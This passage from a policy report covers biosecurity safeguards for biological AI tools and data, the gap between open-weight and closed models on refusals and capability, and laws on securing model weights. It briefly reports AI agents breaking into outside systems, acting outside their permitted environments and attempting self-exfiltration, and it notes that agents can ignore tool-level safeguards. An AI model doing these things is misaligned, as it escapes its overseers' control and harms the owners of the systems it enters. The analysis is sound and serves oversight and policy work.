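The comparison with banks is only partly encouraging. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money, despite banks' checks. The checks still deter some criminals and leave a trail for investigators, and Feldman and colleagues expect similar benefits for biology. They accept that a state could set up a front institution and that a real scientist could misuse a tool slowly and carefully.

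A university that repeatedly vouches for the wrong people could lose access for all its staff. This encourages it to vet applicants properly, but also to keep quiet about problems it discovers. Hosts would do well to be more lenient with institutions that report their own failures. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access, so that nobody who is banned from one tool can move to another. They leave appeals to each host, which is a weakness because a mistaken entry on a shared list could end a career.

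The proposal works only for hosted tools, and most biological tools are not currently hosted. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that it would require developers to stop making the relevant tools open source.

### Leaving hazardous data out

Developers who want to publish their weights can instead leave hazardous data out of training. Evo 2, a genome model from the American non-profit Arc Institute, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, were both trained without certain viral data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that this made both models worse at tasks involving viruses, as the developers intended.

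In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published its own tests on open-weight protein models. It found that exclusion could weaken the targeted abilities without much damage to others, but that the protection does not necessarily survive further training. As with language models, exclusion is often harder to undo than safeguards added later, but biological models are small, so undoing it may still be practical.

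Excluding data also makes the tool worse for vaccine researchers. They would need a separate version trained with the missing data, and its developer would have to manage access to it. Exclusion can make an open release safer, but it does not prove that the weights are safe to publish. Epoch AI similarly warns against assuming that a model with a safeguard cannot be misused.

Excluding data from a model's training gives less lasting protection if other people can still obtain that data, for example from a public website.

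### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting a small part of newly created pathogen data before AI developers can get it. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) classify data by what an AI model could learn from it. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. Each level adds technical controls to those of the level below.

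| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None | Monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access records, alerts about unusual use, limits on download speed |
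| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, and hidden marks for tracing leaked data |
| BDL-3 | Traits that make viruses more harmful to people | Approval of the intended use | Secure research environments, decoy records, checks on typing and mouse habits |
| BDL-4 | Changes that could make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from, monitoring across institutions |

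At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they would send their programs to the data and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers in England already study patients' records this way through OpenSAFELY. The environment would also prevent researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, since those weights could contain much of what the models learned from it.

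Some of these controls are far from ready. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that hidden marks do not reliably survive editing or laboratory work, and that it may be impossible to hide sensitive data from the researchers using it. Existing health systems have not had to support large AI training runs, which need many more chips.

They would leave most data open because sharing speeds up discovery and lets others reproduce results, and because governments should be reluctant to restrict free expression. A narrow restriction might still achieve a lot, because computing and code are widely available, while producing detailed data on pathogens requires money, equipment and expertise. Epoch AI also thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on data than on computing power.

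Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) overstates support for this framework when it reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed it. According to *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a related proposal published in *Science*, the researchers endorsed a general appeal for controls on access to data, which the proposal then expanded on.

The levels also rest on the assumption that a model needs data about dangerous viruses to become good at predicting or designing them, which nobody has tested thoroughly. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that a model might learn relevant patterns from distant species, because all organisms share ancestors, and that if so, restricting viral data alone may not accomplish much. Jaime Yassif of NTI likewise considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough.

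Bloomfield and colleagues recommend experiments that compare models trained with and without particular datasets. These should come before any permanent law. If hazardous abilities depend on a few kinds of data, the levels are a good plan. If those abilities emerge from biological data in general, a government would have to restrict much more science to get the same protection, and probably should not do so.

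### When an AI agent operates the tool

Biological tools can be hard to use because a user may have to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write code and interpret technical results. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that AI agents could do much of this for untrained people. Agents might also help experts combine several tools. A tool that seems harmless when its developer assesses it alone could therefore be riskier when used with a capable agent.

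Recent experiments suggest that a safeguard inside a single biological tool is unlikely to be sufficient, because an AI agent may not respect it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends putting safeguards in the agent, the tool and the computers they run on. For higher-risk work, these could include restricted access, extra authorisation, records of the agent's actions and human review. Monitoring has to cover the agent's code and tool use as well as the conversation, because each message may look harmless on its own.

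Agents could also weaken managed access by rebuilding a tool from its published paper. Some developers publish a paper even though they withhold the tool's weights and part of its method. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of how well agents can re-create such tools from limited information, and the institute expects them to improve. A developer of a level 4 tool should therefore consider how much its paper reveals, as well as who can download the weights.

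The companies that supply the agents therefore become partly responsible for tools they did not make. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies already have policies that slow the public release of agents that can use biological tools. Those policies do not apply to anyone who runs an open-weight language model.

### What critics object to

Scientists' most obvious worry is that applying for access will delay their work. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and how some scientists find the decisions arbitrary. Feldman and colleagues think a one-time application through an institution would add little to the approvals that researchers already need, but the NIH's experience suggests otherwise. Bloomfield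 and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to an independent body, which would help if someone pays for enough reviewers to meet the deadlines.

Delay would do the most harm during an outbreak, when scientists around the world need data on the new pathogen immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The exemption would have to take effect automatically, or within a day or two, because the early weeks matter most and officials may not yet agree that an outbreak is significant.

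Restricted tools are also harder to publish. One American national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that it had very few journals to choose from when publishing work based on its closed epidemic model. Journals could partly solve this problem by giving reviewers controlled access to such tools. Guerra, whom Axios interviewed about RAND's roadmap on AI bioweapons, argues that governments can fund large new biological datasets and still reserve the most sensitive ones for legitimate scientists.

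Checks on whether users are legitimate tend to favour people at famous universities. A researcher at a new institute in a poorer country may have fewer publications and no institutional email address, but just as good a reason to use the tool. Relying on institutions to vouch for people could make this bias worse, although Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor outsiders. Carter and Butchello prefer flexible criteria and human reviewers. They also argue, reasonably, that hosting a model can make access more equal, because many scientists lack the computers or programming skills to run it themselves.

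However, foreign scientists might be unwilling or unable to use a hosting platform run by the American government. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that some scientists fear that identifying themselves could lead to funding cuts or intimidation over their research interests. A host should collect as little personal information as the risk level allows and keep it away from funders.

Other critics ask what threat these controls are meant to stop. There is little evidence on how much a biological tool would help someone with a laboratory cause harm, and Carter and Butchello found that developers mostly assess risk case by case, with limited guidance. The lack of evidence is a strong objection to heavy restrictions on ordinary tools, but a weaker one for the few tools at level 4, where the possible harm is large and developers cannot recall weights once they publish them.

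Small groups would find it hard to do any of this alone. They would need lawyers to write licences, money to run servers and someone to check applications after the student who built the system had left. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms to host many groups' tools and verify users consistently. They want funders to pay for the platforms and to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules. This is their most practical recommendation, because it would give research groups a reason unrelated to biosecurity to choose hosting.

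### What is already in use

Access to some biological tools and data is already managed, often for commercial reasons or to protect data rather than to prevent weapons. Carter and Butchello report that anyone can use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, while academic and other non-commercial users can obtain the weights. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires users to register and agree to its terms. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, have set up tiered access to sensitive data and tools from a study of DNA screening. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to building a platform for its biological tools.

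NTI's four levels and the three-tier scheme for checking scientists are still proposals, but hosts could adopt either voluntarily. OpenAI's terms for biology customers, which rely on institutions to supervise their own researchers, already resemble part of the three-tier scheme.

To implement the Biosecurity Data Levels, Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would apply to all American scientists, including those without government funding. They suggest that the NIH could start with the researchers it funds if Congress is slow to act. They also think other countries with major biological laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, since open data crosses borders easily.

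RAND is developing a public observatory to track new biological tools, and it will give trusted governments more detailed assessments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own tool's risk and find suitable safeguards. RAND does not intend the calculator's result to certify that a tool is safe. For now, the group that built a tool usually decides whether to publish it.

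## Does guarding closed models help when others are freely downloadable?

Companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of large language models, much as university groups publish biological tools. Anyone can legally download these open-weight models. If one of them could help someone make a weapon about as well as Claude or GPT could, a criminal would have little reason to steal a closed model, and expensive security for closed models would mostly protect their developers' income.

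SecureBio, an American biosecurity research organisation, warns in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that even the best safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are free. The argument is even stronger for theft, because a thief commits a serious crime, may alert the victim and still has to find the hardware to run the model, but gains only the capabilities that free models lack. Money spent on screening DNA orders or preparing vaccines, by contrast, protects people whichever model an attacker uses.

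The strength of this objection depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology and whether the closed models' lead includes anything dangerous.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. By May 2026 it put the lag at four months.

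Four months probably understates the lag. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's definition of catching up is generous, and that closed developers hold back their most capable models. Epoch AI's central scores also suggest a longer lag. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

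It is unclear whether the lag is growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. But CAISI found in its assessment of DeepSeek V4 that the lag was widening, according to *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 on one test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking overall. The Decoder reports that on a set of 41 harder tasks, leading American models fully exploited the flaw in 20, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none.

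There is much less evidence on biology. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, reports that Kimi K3, from July 2026, performed close to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on nearly all the company's tests of drug development and biological data analysis. That is a lag of about five months, even though Kimi K3's coding scores rivalled those of the newest closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found a leading open-weight model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. Neither result shows how much the models would help with a weapon, so five months is a rough guess.

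### Have open models already reached the dangerous level?

Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic protected under ASL-3, was released in May 2025 and scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index. An open-weight model that Alibaba released nine weeks later scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap and the index does not measure weapons-related ability, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that stealing Claude Opus 4 today would give a novice much that they could not get from a downloadable model.

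It is less clear that models of that generation were dangerous. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that it could easily have missed one. If those models did help little, open models of similar ability add little danger, and any serious danger comes from stronger models, some of which are still closed.

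The closed models have kept improving. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on troubleshooting virology experiments, and it scored 52%, higher than every specialist who had taken the test. With a five-month lag, an open model would have reached that level around September. But Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns replacing specialists on a long project, which is different from answering questions better than they do. No public test shows how open and closed models compare on such projects.

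### What BioTIER measures

Open and closed models seem to differ more in what they refuse than in what they can do. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put 542 questions to 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, which went through three rounds of expert review. They fall into three sets:

- 249 questions about the most hazardous information, which a model should refuse to give to any ordinary user
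- 149 about legitimate research that someone could misuse, which a model should answer only for verified scientists
- 144 harmless questions, some of them close to the boundary, which a model should always answer

Each model received every question ten times. Three other models then voted on whether each response contained the substance of what the user asked for. A response that gave the information with a warning still counted as an answer.

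Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 restricted questions, depending on the model. The table gives results for five closed models and the three open-weight models that refused most often. Marshall and colleagues retested four of the closed models in July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Refused in first test | Refused in July retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | Not retested |
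| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B | Open | 47.1% | Not retested |
| GPT-oss 20B | Open | 37.1% | Not retested |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 33.4% | Not retested |

Closed models are not always cautious. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic did not protect under ASL-3, had a refusal rate of only 28.1%. The retests also show that a developer can quickly strengthen or weaken a hosted model's safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by 28 percentage points within weeks while still answering harmless questions almost exactly as before.

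The most cautious models were less useful to legitimate scientists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the questions it wrongly refused were close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

BioTIER does not measure whether the answers were correct or would have helped anyone make a weapon. It also leaves out long conversations and deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, so a high score does not show that a model would withstand a determined user.

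Refusal rates matter less for theft than they seem to, because they describe a closed model running on its developer's servers, and a thief would escape those safeguards. CAISI notes that people who host open-weight models themselves can also bypass the safeguards, however well those resist hostile prompts. Once both models are on private computers, the thief's only advantage is the difference in ability between them. BioTIER therefore gives good evidence that asking an open model is easier than getting past Claude's safeguards, but not that stealing Claude would be pointless.

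### What a few months can buy

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. These results are about hacking, and AISI warned against applying them to other fields.

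The same five months help less in biology. DNA suppliers could update their screening software in that time, and a developer could warn governments about a model's new ability. But even the Covid-19 vaccine took more than twice that long, and nobody can make a vaccine for a pathogen they haven't identified. Stockpiles and detection networks can take years to build, but governments can start on them before a particular model appears, and testing closed models gives some warning of the abilities that public models will soon have.

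If a thief publishes a closed model, that preparation time disappears. Distillation can also shorten it. The lag therefore depends partly on how well developers protect their closed models, so it is a mistake to treat it as fixed when deciding whether protection is worthwhile.

Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased ones. Someone who stole Anthropic's unreleased internal model, for example, would gain a larger advantage over open models than public test scores suggest. Withholding a model protects the public only if nobody can steal its weights.

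Open-weight developers also need to protect their weights when they hold a model back. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk from its hacking abilities, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. During that time, Z.ai needed to protect the weights as much as any closed developer did, because a thief could have published them before Z.ai chose to.

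### Marginal and absolute risk

In its risk reports, Anthropic distinguishes between the marginal and absolute risk from its models. Marginal risk is the risk its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, all closed, and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights to criminals in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that criminals get at least one model is 41%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 35%. If all five do so, it falls to 5%. If a sixth developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, criminals can download them, however well the other five protect theirs.

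A developer gains little by the marginal measure from guarding a model when an equivalent one is already public. Strong security can achieve a lot by the absolute measure, but only if developers also agree not to publish models above some level of danger. The absolute measure is therefore a better argument for a common rule than for one company's spending on security.

Relying on marginal risk alone makes it easy to excuse carelessness. If two companies publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, though together they created the danger. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for CB-2 avoids part of this problem. But a company that ignores marginal risk could spend heavily on guarding abilities that everyone already has.

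### The case for open release

Open-weight models have advantages. A hospital or drug company can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw it. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights. In biology, open models answer borderline questions that the most cautious closed models refuse, which helps students and scientists who have good reasons for asking but no special access.

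In July 2026, American technology companies defended the open release of model weights in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter followed reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. It had 25 corporate signatories at launch (Fortune, 2026) and 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google also signed, but Anthropic is not on the August list.

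The signatories argue that open models increase competition, reduce dependence on a few suppliers and let many more people look for faults. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers cannot control the weights after release. But they point out that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The missing guards on Anthropic's contractor platforms support the point about undetected failures. However, the possibility of a breach is a reason to improve a closed developer's security as well as to distrust it.

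The letter's main safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument is good when applied to cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight them off. The signatories do not mention biology, where the argument is weaker. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, replies in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that an advanced model could help develop a vaccine after an attack, but that many people would die before it was ready.

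The signatories don't ask for every model to be open, and they expect organisations to reserve the most powerful systems for the hardest problems. Someone can therefore support open release in general and still want developers to withhold a few models with dangerous biological abilities. Deciding which models to withhold is difficult. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

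### How long a lag would settle the argument?

If open models caught up with closed ones in biology within a few weeks, securing closed models beyond ordinary commercial practice would do little to reduce biological risk. A weapons project takes months, so a plotter could wait for an equally capable open model.

If freely downloadable models lagged closed ones by a year or more, the case for guarding closed models would be strong. A plotter without access to a closed model would have to wait that long, and governments could use the time to tighten DNA screening and expand vaccine production.

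The current lag of perhaps five to eight months falls between these cases. It is long enough to justify SL3, which is mostly ordinary good practice and also protects against other kinds of misuse. The case for paying for SL4 on biological grounds alone is weaker if a freely downloadable model will match each closed model within months.

The value of guarding closed models depends more on what they can do that open models can't than on how long their lead lasts. If the best closed models could replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon and open ones could not, even a three-month lead would justify very strong protection, because one successful project could cause a pandemic. But guarding closed models would not protect the public from novices, even with a two-year lead, if open models already gave novices all the help they could use.

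Better measurements would narrow this disagreement. SecureBio already combines its biology tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Regular estimates of how far open models lag on that index would be more useful than guesses based on coding and hacking. Developers deciding how much to spend on security also need to know whether open-weight companies will keep publishing their best models. If those companies stopped publishing models above a dangerous threshold, open models could lag behind closed ones for years, and a theft from a closed developer could end that lag.

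## What does the law require, and who checks?

California and New York require large developers to publish how they protect their model weights and to follow what they publish. The European Union's rules go further, because they describe attackers that the defences should stop, and a regulator can demand evidence. No law in any of these jurisdictions requires a developer to reach a named security level such as SL3 or SL5.

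| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | General models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The most capable general models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations |
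| Duty on weights | Publish your own practices and follow them | The same, with more detail | Aim to stop certain attackers, using listed measures or equivalents |
| Must a developer report theft alone? | No, only theft that results in death or injury | No, the same condition applies | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| Time allowed for the report | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

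### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. Its requirement on weights applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The law does not define "unreleased". The word most naturally covers any weights the public cannot download, including those of a hosted model such as Claude, but a company could argue that it covers only the weights of models not yet on sale.

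The law sets no minimum standard for the security that a developer describes, so a company could accurately describe mediocre security and still comply. But the state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise little.

Anthropic uses separate documents for its legal and voluntary commitments. It wrote its December 2025 Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and that framework covers the protection of weights. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the biological thresholds, remains voluntary. Breaking that policy would not by itself violate SB 53, although the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

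A developer whose weights are stolen has to tell California's Office of Emergency Services only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The deadline shortens to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only for events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone still does not have to be reported.

For biological weapons, the injury condition removes most of a report's value, because police, DNA suppliers and health agencies could use a warning in the months between a theft and an attack. After an outbreak, the developer might not discover that its stolen model had contributed.

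SB 53 handles the marginal-risk argument better. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get from a source other than a general AI model. A company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally helpful one that anyone can download.

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, and it has the same injury condition on theft.

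The first version of the RAISE Act was stricter. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to weights among the incidents that developers would have had to report. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. Legislators also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Law firms' summaries of the first version are still online, and anyone relying on them will get the rule on theft wrong.

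New York's law creates a specialist office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017. Developers will fund the office, which can write further reporting rules. It could try to require reports of thefts that have hurt nobody, though a developer would probably object that the legislature had just removed that duty.

### The EU's Code of Practice

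The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice as a voluntary way to comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign in 2025. Its chief global affairs officer objected that the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

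The Code's security commitment, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, starts with a Security Goal, where each company names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code describes them as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, and who start with no access to the company. This closely follows RAND's description of outside attackers at SL3. The goal must also cover insiders, including senior managers, senior researchers, planted spies, and AI models that try to copy themselves out. It does not have to cover state hackers by default, but a company must include any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do.

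No other law comes this close to naming a security level. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy that it apparently wrote for the Code's third draft, called for "at least RAND SL3". The final Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that companies can compare their measures against.

The Code's definition of insiders is wider than the one in ASL-3, which leaves out anyone who can get access to systems that process weights. A Security Goal that copied ASL-3 would seem to fall short of the Code. Anthropic's compliance framework is a separate document and may set a broader goal.

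Most of the measures in the Code are similar to those in SL3. Under the Code, a company keeps a register of every place that holds the weights, encrypts them, checks the backgrounds of people who can reach them, and reviews access at least every six months. It also limits how fast the interfaces to the weights can send out data. The Code calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", a measure closer to SL4. It does not list two-party authorisation or anything like SL5's sealed enclaves. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

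The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. However, a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Since open models are perhaps five to eight months behind, many closed models could lose this protection within a year of release. The exemption is sensible if open models have overtaken the closed ones in biology, but the Code does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a model might fall behind at coding while remaining better at virology.

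Even if nobody has been harmed, a signatory has five days to report the theft of its weights to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The wording awkwardly refers to breaches that the company's own model led to, but the Code defines exfiltration to include a transfer by any unauthorised person.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to impose the fines described in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. These models include Claude Opus 4.

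The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a dispute over the summer's break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and had asked for more, including about security. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that both companies were likely to face EU investigations (Cyprus News Agency, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026). Although these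 cases do not concern stolen weights, they will show whether the AI Office can obtain security information that a company would rather withhold.

### Federal law and biological tools

The American federal government came closer to regulating model weights under President Biden than it does now. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. The reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than for other models, so the order could have covered some specialised tools. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An export rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration would have restricted sending the most advanced closed weights abroad and set security conditions for data centres that held them. The Commerce Department announced in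 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Congress does not appear to have passed any law since then that requires developers to secure their weights. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) presented such a duty as something for Congress to create.

Stealing weights is a crime under general trade-secret and computer-crime laws, but these punish the thief, not a careless owner. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, unless the attorney general allows a delay for security reasons. The theft of a leading model would probably be material, so a listed company could have to disclose it even if California's AI law would let the company keep it quiet.

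SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover specialised biological tools. They apply to models with broad training data and general abilities, which a model of protein sequences lacks, and most biological tools are also far too small to qualify. The RAISE Act also exempts academic research at New York universities. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models apply only to general-purpose models, and it excludes models developed solely for scientific research.

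There is a similar gap for pathogen data. American rules control who may possess certain dangerous pathogens, but no federal law appears to restrict data about them because of what an AI model could learn from it. Making the Biosecurity Data Levels compulsory would require new legislation, or at least new conditions on research funding.

### Who can look inside?

California's SB 53 relies mostly on documents. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law gives the office no power to inspect a company's network, so officials would probably learn of a broken promise from an incident or an employee.

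SB 53 protects employees who report violations or serious dangers, but only if their job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. That probably covers a security engineer. A researcher who notices weights on an unprotected laptop may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The AI Office has much stronger powers. Signatories must give it a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must explain how the company's measures meet its Security Goal. The office can also demand access to a model, order changes, or have the model withdrawn. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with informal talks with companies and keep its formal powers in reserve.

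However, reading a company's explanation does not test its defences. The Code calls for outside security reviews only if a company judges its own expertise inadequate. The report is also due only when a model goes on the market. A company must outline its plans for more advanced models, but it does not have to submit a full report on a model it uses only internally, even though a thief might value that model most.

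Staffing may limit the AI Office too. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model for hiring, noting that it had attracted leading specialists without any regulation to enforce.

That institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, both test Anthropic's models. Outside evaluators use the models through an API, much as customers do. This lets them measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but not whether an engineer could copy the weights. Anthropic also has independent assessors examine its cybersecurity, but it chooses and pays them itself. No government body appears to have the job of trying to break into a private developer's systems to see whether the weights are safe.

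### What should stay secret?

Some secrecy about security is justified because a list of unfinished controls would help a thief. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But officials don't automatically get the full text under either law. The EU's arrangement is better because it gives the regulator nearly everything and the public a summary.

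An exchange between Congress and Anthropic in 2026 shows what happens without such an arrangement. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a letter asking about the incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs or disclosed how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted environments, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

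Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents. He called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs. He was right, but some of his questions were safer to answer in public than others. A description of the internal systems that a compromised model could reach would be nearly as useful to a thief as to Congress. The number of times models had left their permitted environments would be of almost no use to a thief, and would help outsiders judge how serious the problem was. The logs are harder to release because they might expose attack methods or details about the victims. Anthropic could show them to a trusted reviewer, and it had already agreed to work with METR on an independent review.

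The same principle could apply to questions about weights. A developer can publish which attackers it tries to stop, whether outside testers managed to copy the weights, and how many serious weaknesses remain unfixed, without revealing how any control works. Only the regulator and its testers need the rest. But a spy who broke into the AI Office might then find descriptions of every signatory's defences in one place.

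### Should a security standard be mandatory?

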